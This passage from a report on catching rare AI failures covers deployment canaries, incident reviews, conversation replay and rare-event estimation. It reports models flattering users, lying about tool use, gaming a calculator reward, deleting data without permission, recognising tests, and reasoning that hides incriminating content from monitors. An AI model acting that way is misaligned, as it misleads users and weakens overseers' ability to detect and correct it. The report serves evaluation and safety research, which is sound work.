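| Fault | Traffic exposed | Checks that missed it | What revealed it | Time from release to fix |
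|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests, later 16% | benchmarks, safety tests, performance metrics | user complaints | 30 days |
| Anthropic, 2025: corrupted text | some requests to three models on Google chips | the same | investigation of the complaints | 8 days |
| Anthropic, 2025: compiler bug | Claude Haiku 3.5, probably some of two other models | the same | the investigation and further complaints | 10–18 days |
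| Claude Code, 2026: less reasoning by default | users who kept the default setting | internal tests, which showed a small loss of quality | user complaints | 34 days |
| Claude Code, 2026: lost reasoning | sessions idle for over an hour | code review, automated tests, staff use | user complaints | 15 days |
| Claude Code, 2026: limits on answer length | users of three models | several weeks of internal tests | broader tests during the investigation | 4 days |
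| OpenAI, 2025: sycophantic GPT-4o | GPT-4o users in ChatGPT | offline tests, a small live test | feedback and early usage | 4 days until rollback began |
| Google Cloud, 2025: crash in quota checks | none for two weeks, then every region | region-by-region rollout | immediate crashes | 14 days dormant, then 40 minutes to disable |

Several of these faults were so common that a canary would not have missed them for lack of traffic. The misrouting at Anthropic initially affected 0.8% of requests, 8,000 times the failure rate in the running example. A canary with about 375 requests would have had a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request.

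### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs

The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature, conversations of up to a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). These servers gave worse answers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the affected period had at least one message misrouted.

The chance of seeing the fault depended heavily on the platform. On Amazon's cloud platform, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a sample at that peak would have needed about 1,700 requests for a 95% chance of including a misrouted one. On Google's platform, misrouting affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so the same chance would have required at least 750,000. A canary on Google's platform could easily have contained no misrouted requests while other customers were complaining.

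The share of requests affected by the fault also changed after release, although the model did not. On August 29, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent many more short conversations to the wrong servers, and two days later the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A canary in early August would have measured the fault at a twentieth of that peak frequency.

Anthropic normally has engineers spot-check changes and deploys them to small canary groups first, but its evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on August 29 with the load-balancing change. Its privacy controls slowed the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

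A rough calculation shows how pooling results can hide a fault like this. Suppose a model passes 80% of test tasks on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the operator needs about 775,000 tasks before the change and as many after it. If 16% are misrouted, about 2,000 before and 2,000 after are enough. As with errors on a canary, separating the results helps more than collecting more of them. If the operator splits them by type of server, 62 tasks on each type are enough at either misrouting rate.

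The compiler bug shows how the amount of traffic can affect the quality of answers. Claude picks each token from the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find them on Google's chips. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together) and model configurations, the method sometimes discarded the most probable token. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. A lightly loaded canary may form different batches from the full service, so it could miss such a bug even if it received a perfectly representative sample of users' prompts.

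### The Claude Code regressions

Six months later, three changes to Claude Code made its answers worse. Anthropic made the first on March 4, reducing the default amount of reasoning because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal tests had shown that the change made results slightly worse and waits much shorter on most tasks. Users valued the lost quality more than Anthropic expected, and the company reversed the change on April 7. With more canary traffic, Anthropic could have measured both effects more precisely, but it would not have learned which one users cared about more.

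Testing missed the bug in idle sessions because it did not cover the conditions that triggered the bug. Anthropic meant the program to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but the program cleared it again at every later turn of the session. Even tests of the public version rarely reproduced the bug, because an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

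The bug probably affected ordinary metrics. Because it repeatedly removed the reasoning, the service could not reuse stored work from earlier turns, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A canary that tracked reuse separately for resumed sessions might have exposed the bug without anyone judging the answers.

The third change told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the standing instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If the share of tasks passed fell from 80% to 77%, an 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 2,300 tasks per version. The example service's canary handles that many conversations in 33 minutes, so Anthropic had enough traffic to detect the drop but had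 lacked the right evaluation.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

The small live test of the withdrawn GPT-4o update lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. OpenAI's release process also had no evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look specifically for sycophancy.

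OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company initially assessed that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. Separate canaries for each change could therefore all have passed even though the combined update made the model more sycophantic.

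OpenAI also concluded that it had underestimated the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. The weight of these conversations in the sum above had grown, and a tendency to agree with the user did more harm in them than in requests for code. Test prompts collected a year earlier would have given these conversations too little weight.

### Google Cloud's dormant code

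Google's outage came closest to a failure that the canary's traffic had zero chance of triggering. On May 29, 2025, Google added new quota checks to Service Control, the program that decides whether each request to its cloud services is within the customer's limits. Engineers installed the new code region by region. It ran only if a policy used the new checks, and no policy did, so every region passed.

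On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the new code crashed wherever it read the blanks. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and disabled the code everywhere within 40. The largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the restarting programs overloaded a shared database.

Once the policy arrived, this fault was not rare, and the crashes were obvious within minutes. During the rollout, however, a canary of any size would have had no power to detect it. The second change, the policy itself, reached every region at once without a canary.

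### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to test the activation of new code separately from its installation. An operator can install the code turned off, using a feature flag (a setting that turns part of a program on or off), and then turn it on for a small share of users. AWS recommends treating this activation like a canary, and notes that the operator can turn the feature off again without reversing the whole deployment.

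Google now requires flags, switched off by default, for all changes to critical programs, and believes a flag would have let it catch the Service Control bug before release. That is plausible only if someone had also tried a policy with blank fields while the flag was on, because turning on a flag does not create test inputs. Google has also promised to spread new policy data gradually, which addresses the fault more directly because a bad policy would crash one region before it reached the rest.

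Google also decided that requests should go through if a quota check breaks. For a safety filter, the same choice could let dangerous answers through. On February 27, 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused failures on some specific requests (Google Cloud, 2026). The filter lost capacity, and customers received overload errors for almost two hours. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes. The incident suggests that failures triggered by unusual requests were still a problem eight months after the first outage, but it involved a different service, so it is weak evidence about whether the earlier remedies worked.

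A rollout tool can also wait for enough relevant traffic before continuing. According to Graphite, which makes code-review software, Amazon's deployment system can require at least 100 requests to a particular function. If all 100 succeed, the 95% upper bound on the function's failure rate is about 3%, which is enough to rule out code that always crashes but not rare faults. A count of requests to the whole service can miss new code that never runs. Service Control handled huge numbers of requests during its rollout, but none of them ran the new code, so only a count of that code's executions would have revealed the problem.

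A chat service can apply the same rule to kinds of conversation, such as long ones, those in a given language or those that use a particular tool. To rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000 among resumed conversations, the operator needs 30,000 of them without a failure. A 1% canary that collects 1,000 a day needs 30 days, or three if the router sends it ten times as many. Replaying past conversations can test familiar kinds of use faster, but the operator can't set a quota for a kind of use that nobody has thought to list.

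Anthropic's remedies after the 2025 bugs included running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, so that test requests pass through the same routers and servers as users' requests. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken versions, and a deployment test for unexpected characters in the output. These measures fit the faults well. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who criticised the company for relying on more evaluations when it seemed to lack unit tests.

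The regressions of 2026 came from changes to Claude Code and did not affect the underlying servers or the API, so they are not evidence of whether these remedies worked. But faults in another part of the system still got past the company's tests and persisted for weeks.

After those regressions, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. Staff and customers would then use the same software, though staff may still use it differently. Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the idle-session bug. With access to all the relevant code, a reviewer based on Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while one based on Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but one success in one trial is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%,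 and Anthropic did not report how many false warnings the newer reviewer produced.

OpenAI added sycophancy to its release evaluations and said it would block launches over behavioural problems even when live tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers can describe problems that ratings miss, but they are not a representative sample, so a lack of complaints from them is weak evidence about how a model affects users who come to ChatGPT in distress. OpenAI announced these measures within a week of starting the rollback, before there could be evidence of whether they worked.

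## Replaying past conversations before release

An operator can also test a new version on real conversations without showing users its answers. The service can copy live requests to the new version, or engineers can replay stored conversations to it later. Both methods can cover far more traffic than a 1% canary without exposing users to dangerous answers.

### Copying live traffic

Copying live traffic, also known as shadowing or teeing, sends each request to both the old and new versions. Google explains that the old version answers the user, while the new one discards its response. Istio, a program that routes requests between the parts of a service, sends the copy outside the path of the original request, so a slow new version doesn't have to delay the user.

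Engineers can also save the new version's responses and study them. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes tools, such as Twitter's Diffy, that compare the two versions' responses. Such comparison suits services where each request has one correct response. Two language models rarely write the same answer to a prompt, so an operator who copies traffic to a new model still needs a detector to judge its answers.

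If the example service copied all its traffic, the new version would process 3 million conversations in 7.2 hours instead of 30 days. The operator would have to run a second model at full scale for those 7.2 hours.

Copying requests works poorly when they change something outside the model. If both versions share a cache, the original request may already have filled it when the copy arrives, which makes the new version look faster than it is. Google also warns that artificial requests to a billing system could charge real customers, and copied requests could do the same. An assistant that books flights could book each one twice. The operator can block such actions for the copies, but then the test does not cover those actions.

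With copied messages, the new version also has to continue a conversation that the old version began, because the user's second message responds to the old version's first answer.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which the company described in June 2026, uses stored conversations instead of live ones. Williams and colleagues divide it into five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
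2. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment that resembles the live service.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not on the team's list.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to the list, fixes the grading instructions and measures how often each kind occurs. These rates are its forecasts.
5. After release, the team grades the new model's live answers in the same way and compares the results with the forecasts.

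The fifth step is unusual for a safety test, because it can show that the test was wrong.

The method regenerates only one answer per sampled conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, possibly because most of the behaviours on the list can occur in a single answer. This result does not show that harm building up over a conversation is equally easy to forecast.

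The study used about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and made the same forecasts retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set.

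### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest test of a forecast is whether it correctly predicts that a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led models to misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

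Half of the Challenging Prompts errors came from extremist content. No model failed any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which was wrong each time. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and Challenging Prompts seven times out of ten. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, about as often as a coin toss.

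The simulation also forecast the failure rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is high partly because some failures are always far more common than others. Calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the real rates had a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

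The team's own test gave a similar result. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It beat rate estimates based on Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes and does not treat the result as confirmatory. With the forecasts made before release, the p-value was 0.13.

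The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which an operator relying on the old rate would have missed. But it underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

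The simulation was more accurate than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This advantage is useful only if the operator can tell in advance which rates will change that much. The forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least a factor of 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them, so a large predicted change was a reason to investigate but not a reliable warning.

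### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live service, or because users' conversations change after release. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to it after its release.

Suppose a failure's true rate is 20 per 100,000 answers. Replaying the new model's own conversations gives a rate of 10, and replaying the old model's conversations gives 8. The environment then accounts for a factor of 20/10 = 2 and the change in conversations for a factor of 10/8 = 1.25, so the true rate is 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times the forecast of 8. If the two errors are in opposite directions, they partly cancel.

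Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated answers with different software from the live service's, and says it has since fixed this.

Changes in traffic mattered less, but these releases were closely related models, and a model with new abilities might attract uses that are missing from old conversations. Williams and colleagues also found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. They had sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but concluded that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

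An operator can measure the environment's error before release by replaying the old version's conversations to the old version itself. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this check on GPT-5.5 found a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared the replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new family, with the replay of GPT-5.5, so that errors affecting both models equally would cancel. The comparison does not remove errors that affect only the new model.

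The comparison found four significant changes, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple tests. With about 20 categories, chance alone would likely produce up to two such results.

There is little evidence yet on how well the improved method forecasts. In April 2026, OpenAI still called it experimental in the GPT-5.5 system card and warned of biases that were sometimes significant. OpenAI later changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against live traffic.

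### Whether models recognise a replay

Models can sometimes recognise that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, the tests underestimate its failure rate. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem because real users wrote the prompts.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. They also used monitors to search its reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or supervised.

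| | Real use | Replay | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% in alignment tests, none in ability tests |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

GPT-5.2 mostly identified standard tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

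Replay produced slightly less of this reasoning than real use did. A reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests that tool errors and other surprises, such as unexpected file changes, prompt models to mention tests. If live tools fail more often than those in the replay, that would explain the difference.

These results are strong evidence that replay looks more natural than standard tests. They are weaker evidence that a model could never recognise a replayed conversation, because GPT-5.2 had no specific instructions to look for signs of one, such as earlier answers in another model's style.

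### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other services. Engineers usually cannot restore all the files and services to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to forecast.

OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding tasks. GPT-5.4 had originally performed the tasks, and GPT-5.5 continued them. The simulator had access to the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. If the agent repeated an earlier command, the simulator could return the original result, including any error.

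To measure realism, OpenAI showed another model the real and simulated continuations of the same task and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this information and 49.5% when it had all of it. A perfect simulation would score 50%. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

The original record is less useful when the new model approaches the task differently. Replay may therefore be least realistic where the new model's behaviour has changed most, which is also where a new kind of failure might appear.

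The simulations predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more severity 3 actions, such as deleting data without permission, than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of OpenAI's internal use found a similar increase. OpenAI reports about 53% fewer flags at severity 3 or above for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. Part of this drop may come from weaker detection, because the monitor reads the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information.

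### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations to each of three newer models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted 64% of the time which of two models would have the lower failure rate.

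In a wider comparison with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to tool use than for the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages. Even so, the old conversations triggered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although none of the models in the original conversations was known for it.

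Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of those models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical. One explanation they offer is that both rankings mainly reflect common failures. If so, a model's good ranking would be little evidence that it avoids rare, severe failures.

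### How replay compares with a canary

| | Replay | Canary |
|---|---|---|
| Users exposed to failures | none | everyone in the canary |
| Main limit on sample size | cost of generating and grading answers | traffic share and time |
| Conversations | past ones, which the old version began | current ones with the new version |
| Users' reactions to the new version | missing | included |
| New kinds of use | missing | included if canary users try them |
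| Faults in live servers and routing | usually missed | included if the canary uses the same systems |

Replay would probably have missed Anthropic's misrouted requests, because the fault was in live routing, not the model. It could have revealed the sycophancy of OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, but only if a grader had looked for it. Replay also cannot show whether users follow dangerous advice, or whether flattery makes them return more often.

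Engineers can reuse the same conversations for every new version and generate many answers to each one. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, which makes the overall rate one in a million. Replaying 100,000 conversations once has a 9.5% chance of revealing the failure. Replaying each of them 30 times raises this to 93%, because the sample contains about ten risky conversations and each gets 30 chances to fail. But if one conversation in a million always fails and the rest never do, the chance stays at 9.5% however many times engineers replay the sample.

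OpenAI's published replays were too small to measure the failure in the running example. The company says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At ten answers per conversation, that is one failure in 20,000 conversations, 50 times the rate in the running example. As OpenAI acknowledges, even a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, because the chance of seeing it even once is about 9.5%. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations.

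An operator could, in principle, run a much larger replay. If a dangerous answer occurs once in a million conversations, and each conversation has ten answers, it occurs once in 10 million answers. With a perfect detector, the operator would need to regenerate 30 million answers for 95% power. That is about 23 times as many answers as OpenAI's whole study had conversations, but the example service produces that many in about seven hours.

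Grading would be manageable too. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of safe answers would produce 30,000 false flags. If a second model sent 2% of them to human reviewers, as in the earlier example, the reviewers would need about 50 hours to read the 600 answers. With the sensitivity of those two models, the power would be 92%.

This calculation assumes that the replay triggers the failure as often as live use does. If the replay underestimated the failure's frequency as badly as OpenAI's simulation underestimated that of calculator hacking, the chance of at least one dangerous answer among the 30 million would fall from 95% to about 13%.

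## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

If a failure never occurs in a canary or a replay, the operator learns only an upper bound on its rate. To estimate the rate itself, statisticians can either measure how likely each query is to cause the failure and extrapolate to more traffic, or make the failure artificially common and correct for that afterwards. Neither approach exposes users to failures, but both can take a lot of computation.

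### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues call a query's probability of producing a given failure its elicitation probability. A query that produces the failure once in 1,000 answers is far more worrying than one that produces it once in a billion, but a tester who asks each query once will almost certainly get safe answers to both.

The method converts each test query's elicitation probability, p, into a score:

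ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Riskier queries have higher scores. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, the share of queries above a high score often falls exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share then follows a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. Among n queries, the riskiest should score close to the level that only one query in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives that level, and reversing the first formula turns it back into a probability:

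ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

The slope a is negative, so the highest risk grows with n. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p(n) by the same factor.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants to know how often a recipe assistant will answer in rhyme. In a test of 1,000 queries, the query most likely to produce a rhyming answer does so with probability 10⁻³, and one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. As the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000, the magnitude of the exponent shrinks from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Extending the line through these two points gives the last three rows of the table.

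| Number of queries | Exponent | Riskiest query's chance of a rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | −1.27 | 1 in 18 |

The developer can also average the fitted probabilities to get an overall rate. In this example, the riskiest 1% of queries would contribute about five rhymes per million answers. Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would have only about a 0.5% chance of producing one of those rhymes.

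### How accurate the extrapolation is

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. For each of 19 kinds of hazardous information, another model wrote 100,000 queries. The team then calculated the probability that the tested model would give one fixed harmful answer. That calculation takes a single pass through the model, while estimating a small probability by sampling can take thousands of answers.

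When the team extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all settings, including tests with as few as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

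The forecasts, which used only the ten highest scores, were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The forecasts' errors are mostly overestimates, which waste some of the operator's effort but are safer than underestimates, which can let a dangerous version through.

Operators usually care more about the chance of at least one failure in all traffic than about the riskiest query. Forecasts of that chance from tests of 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average for deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries.

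A fixed answer is only a proxy, because a model can word the same information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team drew 100 to 500 answers to each query and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was a factor of 1.5, but this test involved much higher probabilities, which are easier to measure.

Sampling requires many answers when failure probabilities are low. If each of 1,000 queries fails once in 10,000 answers, it takes 30 million answers in total to give each query a 95% chance of failing at least once, as many as in the large replay in the previous section. Jones and colleagues suggest that sampling stop early for queries that are clearly not among the riskiest.

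The extrapolation also assumes that risk rises smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A bug that breaks every conversation in one rare situation and no others violates this assumption. If the test contains no example of that situation, the ten highest scores hold no information about the bug.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from an altered model that fails often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the altered model gives it with probability q(y), the estimated failure rate from N answers is

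estimate = (1/N) × sum of p(y)/q(y) over the answers that fail

Suppose a model gives a bad answer to a certain query one time in a million, and that the answer has two possible wordings. Wording A has a probability of 0.2 in a million and wording B has a probability of 0.8 in a million. The table compares two altered models.

| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original model | 0.2 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
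| Probability in a good altered model | 10% | 40% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Probability in a poor altered model | 50% | 0.01% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0000004 | 0.008 |

With the good altered model, 1,000 answers contain about 500 failures. Weighting each failure by 0.000002 gives an estimated failure rate of 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 3% of that estimate. Ordinary sampling would need a billion answers for the same precision.

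The poor altered model produces just as many failures, but nearly all of them use wording A. In about 90% of tests with 1,000 answers, wording B never appears and the estimate is 0.2 in a million, a fifth of the correct rate. In most of the other tests, wording B appears once, and its large weight raises the estimate to 8.2 in a million, about eight times the correct rate. The estimates still average out to the correct rate over many tests. Reducing the standard error to 3% would take 6.4 million answers.

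The tester may not notice the problem, because when wording B is missing, all the failures have the same small weight and the result looks as precise as the one from the good altered model. A good altered model therefore has to make failures common while producing them in the same proportions as the original model.

### Estimating harmful answers with 1,000 samples

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers from five open models in the Llama, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families. They steered each model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity so that it refused less often. To keep the steered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' word probabilities or let the original finish an answer that the steered model had begun.

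The team first showed that testing one answer per query can miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always used the most likely next word. When the team drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

For most requests, 1,000 answers from the altered model gave about the same failure rate as 10,000 from the original. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts on two of the models, with 20 questions for each. The savings are useful, but the comparison covers only fairly common failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, the original model's sample contains one on average. The team also left out requests for which that sample contained no failures, though these most need a better method.

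The estimates varied greatly with wording. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording. An accurate estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to the rate for people who ask the same thing differently.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewritten requests to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split would put rewordings of the same request in both.

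### Training the altered model for rarer events

Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimated much lower rates in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026). They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original's word probabilities. The penalty increased if a few weights started to dominate.

The team tested 319 harmless events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. Most events were the appearance of a particular word, and others were combinations of words or a high score from a profanity detector. The rarest had a probability of about one in a billion.

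For words that appear once in 10 million to 100 million 50-token outputs from GPT-2, a new estimation method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even with training included, the new method used about 950 times less compute.

For more common events, training can use more compute than it saves. The table shows results for GPT-2 when three words had to appear in a given order within ten tokens, at the same required accuracy.

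| Words | Rate | Ordinary samples | Samples after training | Total cost compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |
| the, was, people | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 2.4 times higher |
| a, the, king | 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times lower |
| the, was, village | 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times lower |
| the, was, connect | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times lower |

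Ordinary sampling, like a canary, needs about 3/p samples to detect an event with probability p. Training an altered model takes less work overall than ordinary sampling once the event is rarer than about one in 30,000. It saved less when the words could appear in any order, because the altered model then had to cover every order.

The team could check rates as low as one in a billion when the event was the model producing a particular word. At every step, the model assigns a probability to that word, even if it then picks another. Adding up these probabilities over many outputs gives an accurate rate even if the word never appears. At a rate of one in a billion, counting appearances would take about 100 billion outputs for a 10% standard error. Adding up probabilities does not work for dangerous answers, because they have no fixed wording.

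Training also needs a measurable signal that increases as the model gets closer to the failure. When the failure is producing a particular word, the signal is that word's probability. When the failure is an agent deleting important data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command. They warn that you cannot tell from the weights in a sample whether the altered model has missed an important way of failing, as happened with wording B above.

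### Estimating rates without access to the model's weights

Both of these importance-sampling methods require the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models do not have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones.

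In one test, they estimated how often random prompts make Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce at least 6,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 prompts, each a random string of about 40 tokens, and found that a tenth of the responses exceeded 492 tokens. They then made small changes to those prompts, keeping only variants that stayed above 492, until they had 1,000 again. A tenth of these exceeded 1,022 tokens. In the next round, a tenth exceeded 2,243, and in the last, 23.3% reached 6,000. The estimated probability is

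0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 2.33 in 10,000

This took 3,700 requests. The same number of ordinary random prompts would have produced less than one such response on average.

The team tested excessive length on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, and repetitive text on the open models only. Each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 requests. The lowest estimate, the Claude figure above, is still high enough that a 1% canary of the example service would have 95% power to detect a failure that common in about three hours.

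The rates apply only to the random prompts, which a small language model helps to generate. Replacing that small model lowered the estimated rate at which Qwen3.8-27B produces repetitive text from 5% to 0.09%. Eshra and colleagues say their results should not be read as rates in real use. The method also needs a score with intermediate values. Length provides one, but a grader that labels answers only as safe or dangerous does not, so the operator would need one that also rates near misses.

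### A benchmark for altered models

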